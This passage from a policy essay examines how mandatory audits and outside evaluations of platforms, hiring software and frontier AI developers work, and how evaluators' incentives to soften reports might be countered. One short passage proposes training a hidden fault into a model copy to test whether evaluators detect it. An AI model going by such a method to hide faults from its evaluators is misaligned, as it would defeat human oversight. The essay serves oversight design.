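Auditors had more trouble with duties that call for judgement. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed what the first 19 reports concluded about "systemic risks", such as threats to fundamental rights or public health. Most auditors checked whether the platform had a documented process for assessing these risks, but they rarely checked whether the resulting assessments were right. For example, a platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact.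 Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but didn't identify any features that the companies should have assessed.

Part of the problem is that nobody has settled what a good risk assessment looks like. Forvis Mazars, an audit firm, asked for the Commission or an independent body to set common criteria, and recommended that until then auditors use the criteria each audited company provides. Under that approach, an honest auditor can still pass a company with low standards.

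*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined how the first 19 audits verified platforms' transparency reporting and found significant challenges. This matters because outsiders depend on platforms' own data to judge how well they moderate content.

Auditors also avoided some of the most contested questions. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG advised its members that they should often withhold a conclusion on any duty the Commission was already investigating. Four platforms (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) therefore got no opinion on their systemic risk duties in the first round. The group explained that the Commission might hold evidence the auditor hadn't seen. Albert thinks the auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. If he is right, the threat of being sued discouraged auditors from giving opinions, whereas in the simple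 model of client-pays auditing it makes them more honest.

X, formerly Twitter, had hired FTI Consulting, which was outside that group. FTI's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024) was the only first-round audit to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. X told FTI that a separate assessment of its data risks existed but never handed it over. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up while limiting their reach. FTI objected that X treated this policy purely as a safeguard, when it could also create risks.

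X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and the uncertain meaning of the rules. For the second round of audits, X hired BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation and, by KPMG's count, gave no negative opinion on any individual duty. BDO's overall opinion was still negative because so many investigations were open, so a reader who looked only at that opinion would have missed the change in the opinions on individual duties.

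X may have switched auditors for other reasons, such as price, and AliExpress also changed auditors. But the Act did not stop a company from replacing an auditor that had criticized it with one whose trade group had published advice to stay silent. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, based on its own investigation.

### New York's audits of hiring software

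New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses automated software to screen candidates must get an independent bias audit every year, post the results and tell candidates about the software, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* summarises. The auditor can't have helped build or use the software, or have a financial interest in the employer or the software company. Either the employer or the software company can commission the audit.

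The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest share. If a tool advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although it might be sued under ordinary discrimination law. The law doesn't require figures for age or disability.

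Few employers seem to publish the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for them from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, concluded that it doesn't apply, or doesn't use such software.

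New York State's Comptroller reviewed how a city agency enforced New York City's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases at the same companies. The agency had particular trouble when an employer disclosed neither its use of AI nor an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). In those cases, applicants can't complain because they don't know that software rejected them. The agency has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

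### The Illinois law for AI developers

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, an AI safety law, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already required large AI developers to publish safety information, but Illinois was the first state to add a yearly outside audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had tried and failed to get audits into the other two states' laws. The Trump administration strongly opposes state AI laws, but OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, according to the Daily Herald.

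Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires outside audits of developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. From 1 January 2028, each developer must follow its framework and hire an auditor every year to check whether it did so and met the Act's related publication rules.

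The developer writes the framework, so it sets much of the standard it will be audited against. The framework has to cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, but the developer chooses which tests must finish first. The outside tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished after most of the company's staff could use the model. An auditor would have to report this only if OpenAI had promised in its framework to wait for those tests. A developer can also loosen its framework if it publishes a justification within 30 days.

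Auditors will have stronger rights than most AI evaluators have now. They can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, whereas Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests. The developer can still make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". The rule would clearly stop a shareholder from auditing a developer, but it is much less clear whether it would stop Accenture, which sells and installs Claude with Anthropic, from auditing Anthropic. Auditors must also disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone who works on the audit.

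The developer must publish a summary and the report within 30 days, but it can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety. Anthropic redacted METR's November report on the grounds that the details would help its competitors, and that reason would probably qualify. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why. The Act entitles even the state's attorney general to only the redacted report, although a lawsuit might uncover the rest.

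Nobody licenses the auditors or reviews their work. The Act requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which do not yet exist for AI safety. A developer that skips its audit or violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue to collect these fines, and a person harmed by a model cannot sue under the Act.

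### The EU's code for AI models

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with testing models rather than auditing companies. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* notes that signatories must give these evaluators adequate access, information and time.

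The Code has two exceptions. The developer can skip outside evaluation if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip it if it looked early enough for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, but couldn't appoint one. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

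The first exception saves evaluators from repeating work on minor updates, but the developer makes the comparison and may misjudge a new model because no outsider has tested it. The second exception may matter more while experienced evaluators are scarce. METR was too busy to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, and if other evaluators were equally busy, a developer could release a model with no outside evaluation and still comply with the Code. The developer would have to justify this to the EU's AI Office, which also receives any available reports from outside evaluators, but the public may see only a summary.

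### Proposals in California and Congress

CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) lists California among the governments that want mandatory AI audits. The state's 2025 frontier AI law did not include an audit requirement.

The federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, is more detailed. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill still in committee in September.

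The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two levels of checking. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework. Much of the bill's wording matches the Illinois law, but the bill would also require the developer to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything it published with redactions.

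Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the department. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate, which isn't part of the Illinois audit. It would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the report before officials saw it. A verifier could hire subcontractors but would stay fully responsible for their work, as a bank does for its vendors' work. The verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its willful misconduct had killed or seriously injured someone.

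The bill would also override state laws on AI audits, according to BillTrack50's *US HR9925* (2026). If Congress passed it in that form, it could replace the Illinois audits before they began.

### What changes when an audit is compulsory

| Law | What the outsider examines | Who chooses the outsider | Who checks the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Whether a platform met its legal duties | The platform | The platform, before hiring |
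| Local Law 144 | Whether hiring software selects some groups less often | The employer or software company | No licensing body |
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether a developer followed its own framework | The developer | No licensing body |
| EU Code of Practice | How risky a model is | The developer | The developer, which must explain its choice to the AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed, largest developers) | Whether precautions are adequate | The developer, from a licensed list | The Commerce Department |

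A developer that volunteers for an evaluation can respond to a harsh report by never hiring an evaluator again. When the law requires an audit, the developer has to hire someone, so it has little reason to replace an honest auditor unless a more lenient one is available. X could expect to gain from switching to BDO because BDO's industry group had already announced how its members would treat duties under investigation.

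A mandate also changes what the client wants. A company that pays for red teaming before a release usually wants to know what is wrong with its model, while one that hires an auditor because the law requires it may want only an acceptable report at the lowest price. The plants in Gujarat, which were also under a mandate, paid their auditors well below what a proper audit costs.

Critics argue that audit laws let companies pay for compliance without facing scrutiny. New York's record is arguably worse, since it is hard to tell whether most employers complied at all. Compliance in Illinois will probably be easier to check. Its audit rule will cover a few very large companies, which have to register with the state every year. The state will publish the list, so journalists and competitors would notice if a company on it failed to publish an audit.

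Audits under the Digital Services Act are a better guide to what AI audits will find. Auditors gave paying clients failing marks on duties with a clear test, such as sending a notice on time, but were much more cautious about whether a platform had judged its risks well. Illinois auditors will probably be able to say whether a developer ran the tests it had promised in its framework, which would be useful because outsiders can rarely check this now. Compliance will be harder to assess when it depends on a judgement. METR thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI research by July, but Anthropic disagreed. An auditor that Anthropic had chosen could have accepted the company's interpretation and truthfully reported that the company had followed its framework.

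## Ways to change who chooses, pays and checks the evaluator

Most laws that require an outside check let the developer choose and pay the checker. Reformers have proposed remedies that range from a disclosure form to taking the hiring decision away from the developer. The inequality used earlier for paid auditors can help compare them. An evaluator gains by softening a report when *q·F* (the added chance of losing the client by reporting honestly, times the client's future fees) exceeds *p·L* (the chance of discovery, times the penalty). A remedy for softening has to lower *q·F* or raise *p·L*.

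### Disclosure and minimum terms

Some evaluators already publish their ties and the terms of their work under AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum issued in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. Under AEF-1, the developer can't control the evaluator's organisation or finances, payment can't depend on the findings, and evaluators choose their own methods. They also complete a checklist covering matters such as conflicts of interest and limits on access and publication.

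A checklist costs very little, but it leaves the developer in charge of hiring. It mainly affects *p*, because readers who know about a tie can ask questions about it. Even this would improve on current practice. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) relies on outward signs to examine the independence of twelve evaluation projects because the contracts are secret.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists five gaps in AEF-1. Evaluators state on its checklist whether anyone on the evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. They can truthfully answer no even if a team member left the developer last month or is considering a job offer from it. METR answered no in its November report on Anthropic, but disclosed elsewhere in the report that one team member had discussed a job there. The checklist for METR's earlier report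 on four developers omitted a contributor's recent job at OpenAI. The scientific journal *PNAS* avoids this problem by asking authors about the previous 48 months.

AEF-1 also lets a competitor of the company being assessed control the evaluator financially, as long as the evaluator discloses the competitor's stake. Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested in 2025, can therefore assess OpenAI under the standard. Nobody has reported that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but AEF-1 would allow the assessment even if it did. American heart associations are stricter with the experts who write their treatment guidelines. An expert with ties to a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on recommendations that involve the product.

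The Forum could close both gaps with a sentence or two each. Bak-Coleman's other complaints concern family and friends, donors with stakes in AI companies, and evaluators' need for future access. Better wording would help with the first two but do little about access, because evaluators would still depend on being invited back even if they disclosed that need.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. It says they should have the same access as the developer's highly privileged employees, be able to speak directly to its board, and have funding that would continue after an unflattering report. The letter also calls on developers to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

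The Forum published the letter on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture. Accenture sells and installs Claude, so it would fail the letter's condition on other business. Two months later Transluce, the Forum's chair, accepted less access at OpenAI than the letter calls for. It had a reasonable case for accepting, since it might otherwise have seen nothing, but developers now know that even the chair will work below the Forum's minimum. The conditions would have more force if members agreed to refuse work that did not meet them, although a developer could then hire a firm outside the Forum.

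### Rules borrowed from financial auditing

Brundage and colleagues propose stricter independence rules for audits meant to provide more certainty. They define four AI Assurance Levels and describe the costs of these levels as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length and cost | What auditors could detect | Main independence rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents | Disclosure of conflicts |
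| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Carelessness and selective use of favourable results | Cooling-off periods, several sources of revenue, published terms |
| 3, high | Years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment | Payment from someone other than the developer, inspection by an oversight body |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement |

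Developers may pay their own auditors at levels 1 and 2, but not from level 3 upwards. Brundage and colleagues did not consider level 3 feasible when they wrote in January 2026, but they called for progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of the year. None was ready when Anthropic hired Accenture in September.

A limit on revenue from any one client reduces *F* relative to the evaluator's size, so the evaluator would have less to fear from losing that client. Financial auditors often use a benchmark of 10% or 15% of annual fees. At 15%, an evaluator would need at least seven clients of equal size. Only four of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index named outside testers, and an evaluator that served those four equally would get 25% of its revenue from each. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher limit. The rule would also have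 the odd result that a small specialist would fail it while Accenture, with its thousands of other clients, would pass easily.

A ban on consulting for audited clients would deal with Accenture more directly, because Accenture would have to choose between evaluating Claude and installing it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that evaluators sell no advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. American law has barred financial auditors from selling certain services to their audit clients since 2002. The drawback is that the people who find a fault often know best how to fix it, and the developer would have to explain the problem to somebody else. The studies of consulting fees are too mixed to show that the ban would make reports much more honest, and the ban would not affect the evaluation fee itself.

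Cooling-off periods delay moves between developers and evaluators, which makes evaluators less likely to be judging recent colleagues or a future employer. In a field this small, a long period could exclude many of the people who know how a leading developer works. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors while someone else leads the audit. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company and require other team members to disclose theirs.

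*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) also proposes rotation, which would make an evaluator leave a client after a set period. Rotation lowers *F* because an evaluator has less to protect if the relationship is about to end anyway. It isn't enough alone, since pollution auditors in Gujarat already had to leave a plant after three years and still filed false reports. Rotation also conflicts with level 3 audits, which need a lead auditor for several years because a large AI company takes a long time to understand. A compromise would be to keep the organisation and replace the person in charge, as American accounting firms do with lead partners every five years.

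### Separating payment from choice

A pooled fund would go further, because developers would pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. In Koivula and Tlaie's version, each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company, about what a large listed company pays for its financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. At $1 million per level 2 audit, even the smallest contribution would pay for ten, so money does not seem to be the main obstacle.

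The weakness of their plan is that companies would join voluntarily. They also want the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, to start the fund. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's moderation decisions, suggests how such an arrangement might work over time. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to run the board for six years, and Meta can't end a member's contract without the trustees' consent. But the board still depends on Meta to refill the trust.

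*Key Institutional Considerations* therefore recommends a compulsory fee that companies would pay in advance. A separate fund administrator would assign the evaluators, and neither companies nor evaluators could help govern the administrator. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use.

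The paper cites several existing schemes as models, but some fit better than others. American public companies pay a compulsory fee towards the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors. The companies still choose and pay their auditors, so this is a precedent only for funding an inspector. Drug companies' fees are a closer model, because since 1992 they have helped pay for the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs, and a company can't take its application to a more lenient agency. Britain's financial regulator can order a firm to pay for an outside review and can appoint the reviewer.

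The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Because the fee would be optional, a developer that disliked its assigned auditor could leave the scheme, even if it could not dismiss the auditor. That would bring back some of the pressure that assignment was meant to remove.

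The Gujarat experiment provides the best evidence for assigning auditors, although it can't separate the effect of assignment from the effects of central payment and re-measurement. Brundage and colleagues note that there is little evidence on other ways of paying auditors.

Random assignment would be harder with AI evaluators than with Gujarat's audit firms. It might send a specialist in testing for deception to test a model's knowledge of viruses, so the administrator would have to draw from evaluators qualified for each task. If only two organisations could do the biology tests, the developer would get the same one again about half the time, and could still reward or punish it in other ways.

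Whoever ran the fund would also become the obvious target for lobbying. The Federation wants a federal clearinghouse partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have left government agencies more exposed to partisan influence, but a federal clearinghouse could be exposed to the same influence. An independent nonprofit would be better protected from politicians, but it would need safeguards against influence from the companies whose money it collected.

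### Licensed verifiers that compete for clients

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes giving private organisations a larger role through "regulatory markets". The government would decide what level of safety it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains the reasoning. Legislators understand the technology less well than the companies that build it, and their rules quickly become outdated. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to find cheaper and better tests.

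Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* supports a voluntary version, in which developers opt in to earn a signal of trust and more legal certainty. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned a related proposal by the policy researcher Dean Ball into model legislation. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot with up to five verifiers.

AI Frontiers objects that developers would usually select and pay the verifiers. A verifier can win their business by offering better tests, but also by being easier to satisfy. Credit rating agencies faced the same temptation, although researchers still disagree about whether competition made their ratings worse. A developer might choose a strict verifier to impress cautious customers, but it has little reason to if it mainly wants legal protection.

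Supporters can reply that the government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence. That threat raises *L*, potentially to the value of the whole business. But the government has to notice the leniency, which is difficult when it has defined success as the absence of rare catastrophes. Ten years without a catastrophe would provide almost no evidence about which verifiers were careful. The government therefore needs inspectors to examine the verifiers' work, and those inspectors need much of the expertise that the proposal assumes governments lack.

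Offering developers protection from lawsuits in return for verification is also risky. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. Injured people could lose their claim against the developer, and the developer would have even more reason to seek a lenient audit.

### Making insurers pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. Each developer would need a policy covering harm to other people, and the insurer would have to assess the developer's risk before setting a price. If the insurer hired an evaluator, it would want an accurate report, because it would lose money if it charged a dangerous company too little.

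In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist give the example of a fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. The company spread ways of preventing fires and encouraged people to build with brick. Dattani co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which helps insurers price AI risk, so he would probably gain business if AI insurance became compulsory.

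Houses in Philadelphia burned often enough for an insurer to learn which ones were dangerous. AI insurers could learn the same way about data leaks or agents that damage a customer's files. A rare catastrophe is much harder to price. If experts agree that one would cost $100 billion but put the yearly chance anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the average annual loss is anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion. Waiting for data would not help much, because ten years without a catastrophe would be 99.9% likely under the low estimate and about 90% likely under the high one.

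An insurer also has too little reason to pay for evaluations when its policy covers only a small part of the possible damage. Suppose a disaster that would cost society $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and the law requires $1 billion of cover. The average yearly loss is then $100 million for society but only $1 million for the insurer. A $1 million evaluation that led the developer to halve the risk would save society $50 million but the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer would not pay for it.

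The Washington think tank CSIS writes in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify their customers' security. CSIS proposes that the federal government cover catastrophic losses. This might persuade insurers to enter the market, but they would then have even less reason to investigate the catastrophic risks that the government had agreed to cover.

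Trout (2024) considers some AI risks uninsurable and would have the government cover them directly. Developers of models above a certain computing threshold would pay the government a risk-based fee for each training run. Setting the fee would take as much guesswork as setting an insurance premium, but the government would be charging for losses that taxpayers might have to bear anyway.

Insurers' interest in accuracy also has limits, because they too compete for customers, and a manager who underprices a rare risk may collect premiums for an entire career before the disaster happens. An employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, asks whether insurers will reduce harm or just help their customers avoid liability. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work mainly for the operational risks of using AI, which seems right. Relying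 on insurers to pay for tests of whether a model could help start a pandemic would be a mistake.

### Public evaluators and second tests

Governments can avoid the problem of client fees by doing the evaluations themselves. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's technical staff at more than 100 and its annual funding at £66 million, much more than most private evaluators have. Public institutes can also use secret information about weapons that a private firm may not see. They have begun to agree on common methods, and the UK institute reported in July 2026 that an international network of public institutes had completed its first best-practice guidance.

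Public evaluators cost taxpayers money and face other pressures. A minister who wants AI companies to invest in the country may not welcome a report that embarrasses one of them. Government salaries make it hard to keep researchers whom developers want to hire. Public funding means the British institute's findings don't depend on fees, but it doesn't entitle the institute to see unreleased models, so the institute still needs developers to provide them.

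Reviewing or repeating an evaluation can expose a softened report, no matter who paid for the evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends that an oversight body review randomly selected evaluations, high-stakes ones, and any that attract credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and serious or repeated failures could cost it its official status. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the oversight body could have another auditor with equivalent access repeat an audit.

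The second evaluator should write its own conclusion before reading the first report, because rerunning the same tests would catch invented or selectively reported results but not a conclusion worded too mildly. It also needs some methods of its own, since repeating a flawed test usually reproduces the flaw.

Honest evaluators will sometimes disagree, so a single milder report proves little, but a pattern is more informative. If an evaluator's conclusions were milder than the second evaluator's in nine of ten comparisons, a result at least that lopsided would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. But collecting ten comparisons would take five years if the evaluator produced ten reports a year and the second evaluator checked a fifth of them.

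*Key Institutional Considerations* suggests the faster method of hiding test cases with known answers among an evaluator's ordinary work. For AI, a developer could train a fault into a copy of its model, and the oversight body could see whether the evaluator found and reported it. This would check the evaluator's work much as a second chimney reading checked an auditor's in Gujarat. It would work only if evaluators couldn't tell the altered model from a real assignment.

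### Applying the remedies to one contract

Suppose a developer is likely to give an evaluator five more assessments at $1 million each, so *F* is $5 million. An honest report raises the chance of losing that work by 40 percentage points (*q* = 0.4). Somebody would catch a softened report 2% of the time (*p* = 0.02), and discovery would cost the evaluator $5 million (*L*). On average, an honest report costs the evaluator $2 million and a softened one costs $100,000.

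These numbers and the effects of the remedies below are invented to illustrate how the remedies combine. The second test covers a random fifth of reports and catches half of the softened ones among them, which raises *p* to about 0.12. With a revocable licence, an evaluator caught softening a report would lose $30 million instead of $5 million.

| Remedy | What changes | Average cost of honesty | Average cost of softening | Gain from softening |
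|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $2 million | $100,000 | $1.9 million |
| Disclosure | *p* rises to 0.04 | $2 million | $200,000 | $1.8 million |
| Rotation after two more assessments | *F* falls to $2 million | $800,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| Pooled payment and random assignment | *q* falls to 0.05 | $250,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Second tests | *p* rises to 0.12 | $2 million | $600,000 | $1.4 million |
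| Revocable licence | *L* rises to $30 million | $2 million | $600,000 | $1.4 million |
| Assignment and second tests | *q* = 0.05, *p* = 0.12 | $250,000 | $600,000 | −$350,000 |
| Second tests and licence | *p* = 0.12, *L* = $30 million | $2 million | $3.6 million | −$1.6 million |

No single remedy in this example makes honesty more profitable than dishonesty for the evaluator. Assignment comes closest, and combining it with second tests is enough. Second tests and a licence also work together, even though the developer still chooses and pays the evaluator, because *p* and *L* are multiplied. The evaluator has little to fear unless someone checks its work and failing the check has serious consequences.

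The model covers only deliberate softening. An evaluator who sincerely gives a friend the benefit of the doubt doesn't weigh *p* against anything. Second tests can still reveal this bias, and cooling-off periods can prevent some of it.

### Fixing payment leaves the need for access

METR takes no fees from developers, so for METR the left side of the inequality should be close to zero. It still has something to lose, because it can't study unreleased models without an invitation. Let *A* be the value of future access to an evaluator and *r* the amount by which an honest report raises the chance of losing it. Softening then pays when:

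*q·F + r·A > p·L*

Suppose access is worth $3 million to the evaluator in the example, and an honest report makes losing it 30 percentage points more likely. This adds $900,000 to the expected cost of an honest report. Even with random assignment and second tests, an honest report then costs the evaluator $1.15 million and a softened one costs $600,000, so the evaluator is again better off softening. A pooled fund can replace a developer's money, but it can't provide access to the developer's models.

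A developer can also weaken a report by showing the evaluator less, and no rule about fees will prevent that. A legal right to relevant material, like the one Illinois will introduce, would help most. Brundage and colleagues add that an independent mediator should settle disputes over access quickly. They also propose that if a company withholds something without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference against the company, as financial auditors can when a client withholds records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also warns against giving developers too much control over evaluators' notes and records, which evaluators would need to defend their conclusions later.

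Publication needs its own rules, because even an independent evaluator with full access can lose its best evidence to redaction. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The company could publish a summary if the auditor attested that it was fair, and an arbitrator would settle disagreements about redactions. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would limit the time and reasons allowed for redaction, but would still let a developer protect critical intellectual property. In a case like METR's with Anthropic, the developer could therefore make much the same argument for redaction unless an outsider had the final say.

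| Remedy | Payment | Access | Personnel | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 disclosure | Reveals ties | Reveals limits | Reveals some ties | Reveals limits |
| Revenue limits, consulting bans and rotation | Reduce dependence | No effect | Rotation reduces familiarity | No effect |
| Cooling-off periods | No effect | No effect | Reduce conflicts | No effect |
| Pooled fund with random assignment | Removes most dependence | No effect | Little effect | No effect |
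| Licensed verifiers | Little effect if developers choose them | Depends on the law | Depends on licence terms | Government may see more than the public |
| Compulsory insurance | Moves the choice to the insurer | Insurer can refuse cover | No effect | Insurer may keep reports private |
| Public evaluators | Remove client fees | No effect without a legal right | Job moves remain possible | Depends on the government |
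| Second tests | Deter softening | Need access themselves | Can reveal bias | No effect unless published |
| Legal access and adverse inferences | No effect | Reduce dependence | No effect | Make omissions costly |
| Arbitration of redactions | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits the developer's control |
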